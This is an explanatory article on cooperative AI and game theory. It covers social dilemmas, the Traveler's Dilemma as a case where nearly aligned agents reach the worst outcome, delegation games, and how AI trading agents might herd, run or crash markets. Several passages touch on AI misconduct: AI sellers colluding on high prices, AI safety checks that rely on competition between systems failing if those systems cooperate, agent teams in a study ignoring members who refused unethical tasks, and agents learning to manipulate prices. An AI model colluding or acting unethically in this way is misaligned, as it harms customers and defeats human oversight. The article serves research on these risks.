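# Cooperative AI and the game theory of AI agents in markets and public infrastructure

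## What is cooperative AI, and what does it take from game theory?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people and organisations around them, can reach outcomes that are better for everyone involved. It took shape around 2020. Much of it concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). Such agents already trade in markets, and as they spread to roads, power grids and computing services, agents with different principals will interact more often. Many researchers in the field analyse these interactions using game theory, the mathematical study of situations, called games, in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own.

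Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in the company's office, is a small example. In short interviews, 69 employees told Anthropic's model Claude what they would sell and what they would like to buy. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for them, with no human stepping in. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people brought in the goods. For a worn folding bike, the seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The seller and the buyer both preferred a sale to no sale, but every extra dollar for the seller was a dollar less for the buyer. When a weaker Claude model represented the seller in another version of the market, the same buyer got the bike for $38.

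In game theory, the two sides are players, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. A sale at any price that suits both players is a Pareto improvement on no sale, but raising the price from $38 to $65 is not, because it makes the buyer worse off.

The analysis takes the payoffs as given, but in practice an agent may have them wrong. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, each agent ranked ten books after a five-minute chat. The agents' rankings matched their people's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their people, not because of how they traded.

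### The Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives

The bike sale was easier than many dealings between agents, because Anthropic had promised that the goods would change hands as agreed. Suppose instead that two agents arrange a swap by post. Each principal owns an item worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other side. Each agent must choose whether to send the item (cooperate) or keep it (defect) without seeing the other's choice. Each principal ends up with 3 if both agents send and 1 if both keep. If only one agent sends, its principal ends up with 0 and the other principal with 4. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard simple model in game theory of how cooperation fails. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff.

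| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best response whatever the other player does. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1.

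Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

Yet mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, raising each player's payoff from 1 to 3. More intelligence does not by itself lead the players to cooperate, because defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates or defects, and a smarter agent will reach the same conclusion. Promising to cooperate does not help either, unless breaking the promise would leave a player worse off.

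In other games, players have different reasons not to cooperate. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) formally defines a social dilemma as a game in which all do better if all cooperate, although individual players may have reason not to. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed or fear, or both, are positive. Greed, T − R, is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear, P − S, is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The table compares the Prisoner's Dilemma above with Clifton's versions of two other classic games.

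| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 | One cooperates and the other defects (either way round) |

(With these numbers, 2R equals T + S in Chicken, so the game doesn't strictly meet the condition 2R > T + S.) In the Stag Hunt nobody gains by cheating a cooperative partner, so cooperation holds as long as each player trusts the other to cooperate. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and cooperating means swerving. Chicken has a further equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. If each drives straight on with probability 1/10, then swerving is worth −0.1 on average and driving on is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, also −0.1, so neither can do better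 by changing. They crash one time in a hundred, although neither has made a mistake. Both games have several equilibria, and the players need to settle on the same one, which game theorists call the problem of equilibrium selection.

### How the field formed

Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. It focuses on AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It aims to prevent large-scale failures, such as destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value for long periods. Clifton expected machine intelligence to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another.

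Much of the agenda draws on theories of why rational states go to war. In one example, two countries each value a territory at d. Fighting reduces each country's payoff by c, and the first country would win with probability p, so the expected payoffs from war are pd − c for the first and (1 − p)d − c for the second. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let a single simulated war decide who gets the territory, which raises each expected payoff by c, to pd and (1 − p)d. With d = 10, p = 0.6 and c = 2, the payoffs rise from 4 and 2 to 6 and 4. The scheme fails if the loser will not honour the result or if the two sides disagree about p, so Clifton treats weak commitments and private information as the more plausible causes of war between rational agents. Clifton also warns that this game-theoretic approach may not work well, because advanced AI systems, or the people who operate them,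 may follow a mix of rules of thumb that no set of payoffs captures well.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the research programme its name. Most of the group worked at the AI company DeepMind, and they wrote as admirers of deep learning and reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward). They defined the field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, to improve their joint welfare. This includes translation software that helps two people deal with each other, as well as agents that deal with other agents. Unlike Clifton, who started from catastrophe, they started from the skills that cooperation requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one of their examples, a car needs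 to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car would make room, but only if the first will keep moving and not stay in its lane. Both gain if the first car can credibly promise to keep moving.

Dafoe and five co-authors took the case to a wider audience in *Nature* in May 2021. They argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). If general training already produces agents that cooperate well, a separate field has less to do. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the article in the Alignment Newsletter, supported its goals but was less sure of its favoured method, training many agents together by reinforcement learning. He thought it might work better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments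 to tune it to be cooperative. The agents in *Project Deal* were general-purpose language models, and they reached agreements without a negotiation protocol built for them. That is some evidence for Shah's guess, although the test was easy because the agents traded in a friendly market among colleagues, with delivery guaranteed.

The article also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures). The foundation notes in its mission statement that the ability to understand others can also help an agent deceive them, and that an agent that can commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a threat. It therefore looks for research that advances cooperation more than it advances deception or threats.

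The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research added $3 million. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer leads the lab, and the Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld* profile lists Oesterheld as its assistant director. Dafoe and Clifton are trustees of the foundation and Conitzer advises it, so their shared view that the field matters should not count as several independent judgments.

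### The case for game theory

Conitzer and Oesterheld's 2023 agenda is narrower and more theoretical than the work of Dafoe and colleagues. They grant that researchers can study cooperative AI through experiments or by observing how humans cooperate. But they argue that game theory is the most natural foundation for its theory, because it provides the language and tools for settings in which several agents each pursue their own objectives. They add that existing game theory is not enough, because it usually deals with people and firms, whereas a software agent may face an exact copy of itself or an opponent that has read its code.

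The agenda covers six topics, arranged roughly from the familiar to ideas that seem far-fetched for humans but may suit AI. The first is repeated games, in which players who will meet again have a reason not to cheat now. In disarmament, which is for games played only once, players take turns verifiably giving up some of their options beforehand. An agent that plays against a copy of itself may reason that the copy will make the same choice. Agents that can read each other's code can make their cooperation depend on what they find there. Self-locating beliefs, which concern which copy an agent is or when or where it is running, matter to an agent that might be inside someone else's simulation. The last topic, equilibrium selection, is relevant to the others because most of these approaches create several equilibria without determining which one to play.

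The thesis has a limit, which one of Conitzer's examples shows. In a talk later that year, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) described two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices for the same biology book by watching each other. One program multiplied the rival's price by a little over 0.99, to undercut it. The other multiplied the rival's price by about 1.27, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy it from the competitor. Each full round raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and the book reached about $24 million. The programs interacted badly, but each followed a fixed rule and neither was choosing a best response. The example is good evidence that interactions need study, but much weaker evidence that equilibrium analysis is the right way to study them. The same doubt applies to the 2010 "flash crash" in the stock market, which Conitzer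 and Oesterheld also cite. Their stronger argument is a worked game, the Traveler's Dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is a terrible outcome even though both agents almost share humanity's goal.

The terminology can confuse newcomers, as Conitzer and Oesterheld admit, because "cooperative game theory" is an established branch of the subject but mostly not the one they use. It studies which coalitions form and what they do, assuming that some mechanism enforces their agreements. If a court could compel both sides of the postal swap to send their items, mutual cooperation would be secure, and the remaining question would be how to divide the gain. Noncooperative game theory studies what each player will do when nothing binds it except its own interest, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma analysis above. Research on cooperative AI needs noncooperative theory because it often cannot assume that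 agreements between agents will be enforced.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

By 2025 the foundation had turned to cataloguing what can go wrong. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has 44 authors, including Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld. It largely leaves aside the benefits that Dafoe and colleagues had put first. Besides the agents' incentives, it covers factors such as private information, weak security and the way small changes can spread through a network of agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues acknowledged that groups of advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, or confined to controlled places such as automated warehouses, so part of the catalogue is a forecast.

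Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by the agents' goals and the system's purpose. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate. Two drivers approaching each other may both want to avoid a collision, but they will collide if one keeps to their left and the other to their right. Talking prevents much of this, since an agent has no motive to mislead another that shares its goal. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even if they aren't hostile to each other. The two agents that keep their parcels in the postal swap are an example, and talking alone will not help them.

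Collusion is the opposite problem, cooperation in a setting where the agents ought to compete. The Prisoner's Dilemma can describe it with the same payoffs. The players are now two sellers, who cooperate by charging a high price and defect by undercutting each other. If both keep prices high, each earns 3 instead of the 1 they would earn if both undercut, and their customers pay more. The customers are not players, so the table omits their loss, and high prices count as a Pareto improvement for the two sellers even though they make the customers worse off.

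Conitzer and Oesterheld write from the perspective of someone who wants cooperation, but they note that many of their questions, such as when learning systems come to cooperate, are equally useful to someone trying to prevent it. Their main example of unwanted cooperation is pricing. They also mention AI safety methods that rely on competition between AI systems, and these methods could fail if the systems cooperated instead.

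## Why is it not enough to align each agent on its own?

An AI agent is aligned with a person or group to the extent that it pursues what they want. Hammond and colleagues point out that most AI safety research deals with one system at a time. Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that even if this research gave every agent a good objective, agents could still come into conflict. Their example is the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two nearly aligned agents end up at the worst outcome. Much of the case for their agenda depends on this example, because we would have little need for a game theory of AI agents if good objectives were enough.

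### Two agents, one service

Two AI agents each provide one part of a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part without seeing the other's choice. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality, q, is the lower of the two levels. Humanity cares only about q and is not a player in the game. Each agent's payoff is q plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, 2 if the levels are the same and 0 if it chose the higher level. The bonus might stand for the effort an agent saves by doing slightly worse work than its partner. The table gives the payoffs for four of the eight levels, with the row agent's payoff first.

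| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **6** | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| **5** | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| **0** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9 and humanity gets the best possible service. But an agent that expects the other to choose 7 can get 10 by choosing 6. More generally, agents that tie on level k get k + 2 each, while an agent that undercuts by one level gets (k − 1) + 4, or k + 3. Undercutting a tie therefore gains 1 at every level above 0. If both choose 0, each gets 2, and an agent that raises its level alone gets 0, so neither has a reason to change.

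Both players choosing 0 is the only equilibrium. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between language models, gives a short proof for equilibria in which both players use the same strategy, which may involve randomising. If the highest level that strategy ever uses were above 0, a player would gain by replacing it with the level just below, which does better against that highest level and no worse against anything lower. The strategy must therefore always choose 0.

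Conitzer and Oesterheld add a stronger claim, that 0 is the only rationalizable strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if a rational player could choose it while believing that the other player is rational too, that the other believes the same of them, and so on. The argument starts by ruling out level 7. Level 6 weakly dominates level 7, because it does better if the other agent chooses 6 or 7 and equally well if the other chooses 5 or less. Weak dominance isn't enough to rule out level 7, because an agent certain that the other will choose 5 or less would be indifferent between the two. But a mixed strategy that chooses level 6 with probability 94% and each level from 0 to 5 with probability 1% does rule it out.

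| Other agent's level | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff from 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average payoff from the mixture | 9.79 | 7.91 | 5.07 | 4.08 | 3.08 | 2.07 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

The mixture beats level 7 in every column, so it strictly dominates 7, and a rational agent never chooses 7. Once both agents know this, level 6 is the highest left, and the same argument rules it out. After seven rounds of elimination, only level 0 remains.

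### How nearly aligned are these agents?

Conitzer and Oesterheld call the agents almost perfectly aligned, which is a generous description of the game above, where an agent's payoff can differ from q by 4 and q only runs from 0 to 7. They note in a footnote that adding more quality levels brings the alignment as close to perfect as one likes. With levels from 0 to 1,000 and the same bonus, an agent's payoff still never differs from q by more than 4, which is now 0.4% of the scale. But an agent that undercuts a tie by one level still loses 1 in quality and gains 2 in bonus, so the undercutting continues until quality reaches 0, and humanity loses 1,000 levels of quality instead of 7.

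The result depends on the size of the bonus compared with a single step, not on the length of the scale. If the bonus for the lower level were 2, with 1 for a tie, an agent at 7, 7 would gain nothing by undercutting. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines a measure of alignment that captures this. It is the smallest weight each player would have to give to the players' total payoff, on top of their own, for the best joint outcome to be an equilibrium. At 7, 7 the total is 18, and after one agent undercuts to 6 it is 16. With weight w on the total, staying is worth 9 + 18w and undercutting is worth 10 + 16w, so the agents need a weight of at least 1/2. This minimum is the same for any number of levels.

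Adding levels therefore makes the agents almost perfectly aligned by one measure but no better aligned by the other. This casts more doubt on the phrase "almost perfectly aligned" than on the argument, because a developer who tested one agent by comparing its payoffs with humanity's over the whole scale would find a tiny discrepancy and might well approve the agent.

### Perfect alignment with different people

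The same outcome can occur even when the agents' objectives contain no error for better training to remove. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's second reading of the game, each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people, and the two groups' interests differ slightly. Both groups want a good service, but each gains a little when its own agent supplies the lower-quality part. The payoffs in the table, including the bonus, are now the groups' own, so neither agent has a flaw to correct. Each group still ends up with 2 when it could have had 9.

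This second reading matters more for markets and shared infrastructure, because agents there act for principals who want different things. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies it in general. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one agent, and the agents then play against each other. In the paper's opening example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. If a car takes the motorway when its passenger would prefer the beachfront road, there is a control problem, because the agent does not do what its principal wants. If both cars take the same road and hold each other up, they have a cooperation problem, which can happen even when each car does exactly what its passenger wants.

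Sourbut and colleagues proved that a cooperation problem alone can destroy almost all of the available value. For any fraction below 100%, there is a game with two players and two actions whose only equilibrium loses that fraction of the principals' welfare, even though each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always plays a best response. For example, in one Prisoner's Dilemma, each principal gets 100 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 101 and the other gets 0. Two perfectly aligned agents will both defect, so each principal gets 1 instead of 100.

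They also proved a version that corresponds to adding quality levels. In a family of games with more and more actions, the two agents' preferences become arbitrarily similar and each agent remains perfectly aligned with its own principal, yet the share of welfare lost in the only equilibrium approaches 100%.

### How people play the game

The economist Kaushik Basu devised the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994, partly to challenge the idea of rational behaviour that the analysis above relies on. In his Scientific American article *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged identical antiques that belong to two travelers. Each traveler writes down a value from $2 to $100. If the numbers match, the airline pays both travelers that amount. If they differ, the traveler who wrote the lower number gets that amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower number minus $2. Claims of $46 and $100, for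 example, earn $48 and $44. If claims could only range from $2 to $9, the payoffs would be exactly those of the two agents. The only equilibrium is for both travelers to write $2, but most people write $100 or close to it.

The size of the bonus and penalty strongly affects what people choose but does not change the equilibrium. C. Monica Capra and colleagues had students at the University of Virginia play for real money, with choices from 80 to 200 cents. The students played repeatedly but were matched at random, so they had little reason to build goodwill. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports the average choices in the last three rounds. The equilibrium is 80 in every column.

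| Bonus and penalty (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average choice (cents) | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

With the smallest bonus, players moved away from the equilibrium as they gained experience, and their average choice rose from about 180 in the first round to 195 at the end. Goeree and Holt found a similar split when 50 students played once at each of two bonus sizes, with choices from 180 to 300. Close to 80% chose the equilibrium when the bonus was 180, and about the same share chose the top of the range when it was 5. Goeree and Holt's explanation is that choosing too high costs little when the penalty is small, so people make more errors in that direction.

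This matters for the claim about near-perfect alignment, because the more nearly aligned the agents are, the less their predicted behaviour resembles what people do. In the eight-level game, the equivalent of the airline's bonus is 2 on a range of 7, or 29%. That lies between the table's 25-cent column, where students had moved about halfway to the bottom, and its 50-cent column, where they had moved nearly all the way. With 1,001 levels, the bonus is 0.2% of the range, far smaller than the smallest bonus the students faced, at which they stayed near the top.

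Lack of skill does not explain all of this. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) asked members of the Game Theory Society to play the original game. According to Basu's account, 51 took part, and 45 of them named a single number to use against everyone. Only three of the 45 named 2, the equilibrium strategy, while 23 named a number from 95 to 99 and ten named 100, which is a dominated choice. The winner averaged $85 a game. A player who named 2 could earn at most $4 a game, so the equilibrium strategy was a poor choice against these opponents. Becker and colleagues also asked the experts what they expected their opponents to do, and very few expected them to play the equilibrium.

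Why people choose high numbers is still unclear. Some may misunderstand the rules. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), a thesis, describes a task in which one person decides alone, so it is clear when they fail to maximise their earnings. Many people failed under plain, fairly standard instructions, and delivering the instructions better halved the problem. Others may care about their fellow traveler. Basu thinks altruism plays a part, but doubts that many people would write 2 even if they were clever and ruthless. In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied each player's bonus separately and found that changing a player's own bonus explained the whole effect of changing both. That suggests people respond mainly to their own stakes. Moro, Auday and Tohmé judged that no earlier proposal satisfactorily explains why experts reject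 the equilibrium when they play each other.

### What the elimination assumes

Each round of the elimination argument requires more than the last. To rule out level 7, an agent only has to be rational. To rule out 6, it must also be confident that the other agent has ruled out 7. To rule out 5, it must also be confident that the other agent has the same confidence in it, and so on. The eight-level game needs seven rounds, and Basu's original needs 98.

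A little doubt can stop the chain. Suppose an agent thinks the other will choose 7 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. Choosing 0 is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, and choosing 6 is worth 10p, so 6 is better when p exceeds 1/4. If the levels run from 0 to 100 and p is the probability that the other will choose 100 rather than 0, choosing 99 is worth 103p, which is better than choosing 0 when p exceeds 2/101, or about 2%. Adding levels brings the agents closer to perfect alignment and also makes the bad equilibrium easier to upset. In a reply to readers of Scientific American, Basu predicted that game theorists would have to give up the assumption of common knowledge of rationality, much as mathematicians gave up the idea of a set that contains everything.

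AI agents might reach the lowest level without such a chain of reasoning. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't need to consider what the other believes. It only has to find that going one level lower gives a slightly higher payoff, and the other agent then finds the same. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that consider only their own payoff, including Q-learning (which keeps a running estimate of each action's value) with random exploration, would converge to 0, 0.

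Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues (2023) partly support this in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*. They observe that neighbouring levels form a Prisoner's Dilemma, while levels far apart form a coordination game. If the only choices were 7 and 0, an agent facing a 7 would get 9 by matching it and 4 by dropping to 0, so if both chose 7, neither would gain by switching. Agents that compare only neighbouring levels miss this. In simulations where successful strategies spread through a population and no new ones appear, the lowest claim took over. When members kept switching to other claims at random, high claims could become the most common, provided the bonus was small. This is not very reassuring, though. In one run of the 2-to-100 game, the most common claim was 96, but members switched with probability 0.7 and the population stayed spread almost evenly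 over all the claims.

### Could one developer give every agent the same objective?

If both agents cared only about q, the dilemma would disappear. Neither agent could lower q by raising its own level, so each could safely choose 7. Both choosing 0 would still technically be an equilibrium, since neither agent could improve q alone. A developer that built both agents could in principle design them to care only about q.

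However, principals have reason to refuse a shared objective. A seller whose agent gave equal weight to the buyer's savings would do well to find another agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers, and they still haggled over a bike because each was working for a different person. Agents from the same developer therefore do not share an objective unless one organisation runs them all for its own purposes.

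Even a common goal may not be enough in practice. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on twelve business tasks that tempt the agents to act unethically. Ten were consulting briefs based on US federal agencies' actions against companies. On average the teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics, which for the consulting briefs meant how well a proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. With Claude Opus 4.1, an older model, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when cases in which a system refused the task were excluded. Team members worked on narrow parts of a problem and lost sight of the wider constraints. When some refused to take part,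 the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

Unlike players in a Traveler's Dilemma, the agents in these teams had nothing to gain by undercutting one another, yet the teams behaved worse than their members did alone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses this study and several like it to argue that alignment does not carry over from individual agents to groups, but concedes that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies are good evidence that a developer cannot test agents one at a time and assume the group will be safe, but they don't confirm the game-theoretic argument, which is about perfectly aligned agents.

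### A missing guarantee is not a forecast

The Traveler's Dilemma is a counterexample to the claim that aligning each agent guarantees a good joint outcome. One valid case is enough to refute that claim, regardless of how people play the game in a laboratory. But it doesn't show how many real situations have the same structure, so it cannot establish that well-aligned agents will often do badly together.

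Some evidence suggests that aligning individual agents is still worthwhile, even though it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each and varied four things in turn: how well each agent was aligned with its principal, how well it pursued its own goals, how similar the agents' goals were, and how well the agents could cooperate. The principals' average welfare rose with all four. Alignment made more difference than capability in these small games, where coordinating is fairly easy. Because the payoffs were random, the results don't show how often a power grid or a stock market resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that several imperfectly aligned agents can together serve a user well, so perfect individual alignment may not always be necessary either.

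Sourbut and colleagues also proved that if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and plays its best response, and the agents are fully able to cooperate, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no principal could be made better off without making another worse off. The outcome may not have the highest total welfare, because the agents may in effect give some principals' interests more weight than others'. The proof assumes the ability to cooperate, whether it comes from communication, commitments, norms or institutions. Conitzer and Oesterheld's six topics are mostly about how to give agents that ability.

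## How can trading agents destabilise a financial market?

On 6 May 2010, in what is now known as the flash crash, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level, according to a law firm's note (Posner, *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*). Trading programs played a large part in the fall. They were much simpler than today's AI agents, but the crash left unusually detailed records of how automated traders affect one another in a real market.

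### What happened in the flash crash

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report describes how a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which follow the value of the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if volume doubled, so would its sales. Volume often jumps when traders are alarmed, so the rule could make the program sell fastest when buyers were most nervous.

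The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45 p.m. buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of the E-mini steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back near their previous levels.

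Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to see what the fastest traders had done. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because, on the three days before the crash, these accounts bought and sold constantly but held only small positions. The 16 accounts made up about 34% of trading on those days. On 6 May they never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while prices fell further.

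Even so, the statistical relationship between these traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the days before, so they had not changed their behaviour. A regulator who had studied each of them on an ordinary day would have learned accurately how it behaved but would have had no warning of the crash.

The sell program followed a fixed rule, and the high-frequency traders showed no sign of adapting, so the flash crash is not evidence about learning agents. It does show that programs can empty a market of buyers within minutes even though nobody designed them to. The sell program was not the only cause. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner concluded that there was "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day and sellers were already struggling to find buyers.

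AI agents could destabilise a market in at least three ways. They may herd, because they react alike to the same signal. They may run, because each benefits from getting out before the others do. Or they may manipulate the market, because they have learned that moving the price is profitable.

### Herding

Suppose 1,000 investors each ask an AI adviser what to do after bad news, and each adviser recommends selling with probability 10%. If the advisers decide independently, about 100 investors will sell, and more than 130 would be very unusual. If all the investors use one model that gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 100, but there is a 10% chance that all of them sell and a 90% chance that none do. Each investor has the same 10% chance of being told to sell in both cases, so testing one adviser would not reveal the difference.

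This can matter even if the advisers are not identical. If p is the chance that an investor sells, N the number of investors and ρ the correlation between any two investors' decisions, the variance of the share who sell is p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. With p = 0.1 and N = 1,000, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the number of sellers from about 9.5 to about 95. At that correlation, adding investors would do little to reduce the variance of the share, because a larger N shrinks only the second term in the brackets.

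When sales lower a price, the fall can trigger more sales. If every 1% fall causes sales that lower the price by a further r%, an initial fall is multiplied by 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. A 2% fall becomes 4% if r is 0.5 and 20% if r is 0.9. The more investors follow similar rules, the higher r is likely to be, so each new user of a popular model can add more risk than the one before. The formula leaves out bargain hunters, who may buy as prices fall and so lower r.

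Professional market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell at all times, also cushion a fall in prices, but they can withdraw. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a threshold at which this support collapses. It also finds hysteresis, meaning that a return to the threshold is not enough to restore the support. The paper argues that regulators need statistics on how successive price changes are related. One is the variance ratio, which is the variance of two-day returns divided by twice the variance of one-day returns. The ratio is above 1 when price moves tend to continue.

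One shared influence can move a whole simulated market of language-model traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), researchers added the same instruction to every trader's prompt. Instructions that encouraged the agents to follow trends made price bubbles larger, and instructions that tied them to the asset's underlying value made the market more efficient. The paper recommends such prompts to policymakers as a way to prevent crashes. But regulators do not write traders' prompts, and the experiment is equally good evidence of the danger, since a popular trading app could spread a bad instruction just as widely. *Machine Spirits* (2026), another experiment with language-model traders, found that experience did not eliminate bubbles.

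### Runs

Agents can herd without considering one another, but in a run each agent's decision depends on what it expects the others to do. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. Each depositor had good reason to withdraw once the others were doing so, but the rush forced the bank to sell assets faster and helped bring it down.

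Investment funds can suffer runs too, and Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, use one as their model. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty of them choose between redeeming, which means taking their money out now, and staying, while the other 20 always stay. An investor who redeems gets 1. To pay out that 1, the fund has to give up assets worth 1.25, because it must sell them in a hurry. The remaining assets grow by a factor of 2θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the economy, and the investors who stayed share the result. If W investors redeem, each of the others gets

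(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W) × 2θ.

The table shows what this means when θ is 0.6.

| Other investors who redeem | 0 | 10 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from staying | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Payoff from redeeming | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An investor does better by staying if they expect fewer than 20 others to redeem, and by redeeming if they expect more than 20 to. The game therefore has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where all 30 investors stay and get 1.20 each, and one where all 30 redeem and get 1 each. This is a Stag Hunt with 30 players, and a bank run has the same structure.

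Both equilibria exist only when the economy is neither very weak nor very strong. If θ is below 0.5, staying pays less than 1 even if everyone stays, so redeeming is the dominant strategy. If θ is above about 0.76, staying pays more than 1 even if all 29 others redeem, so staying is dominant. Between these values the theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur, so Anand and colleagues had AI investors play the game to see which one they reached.

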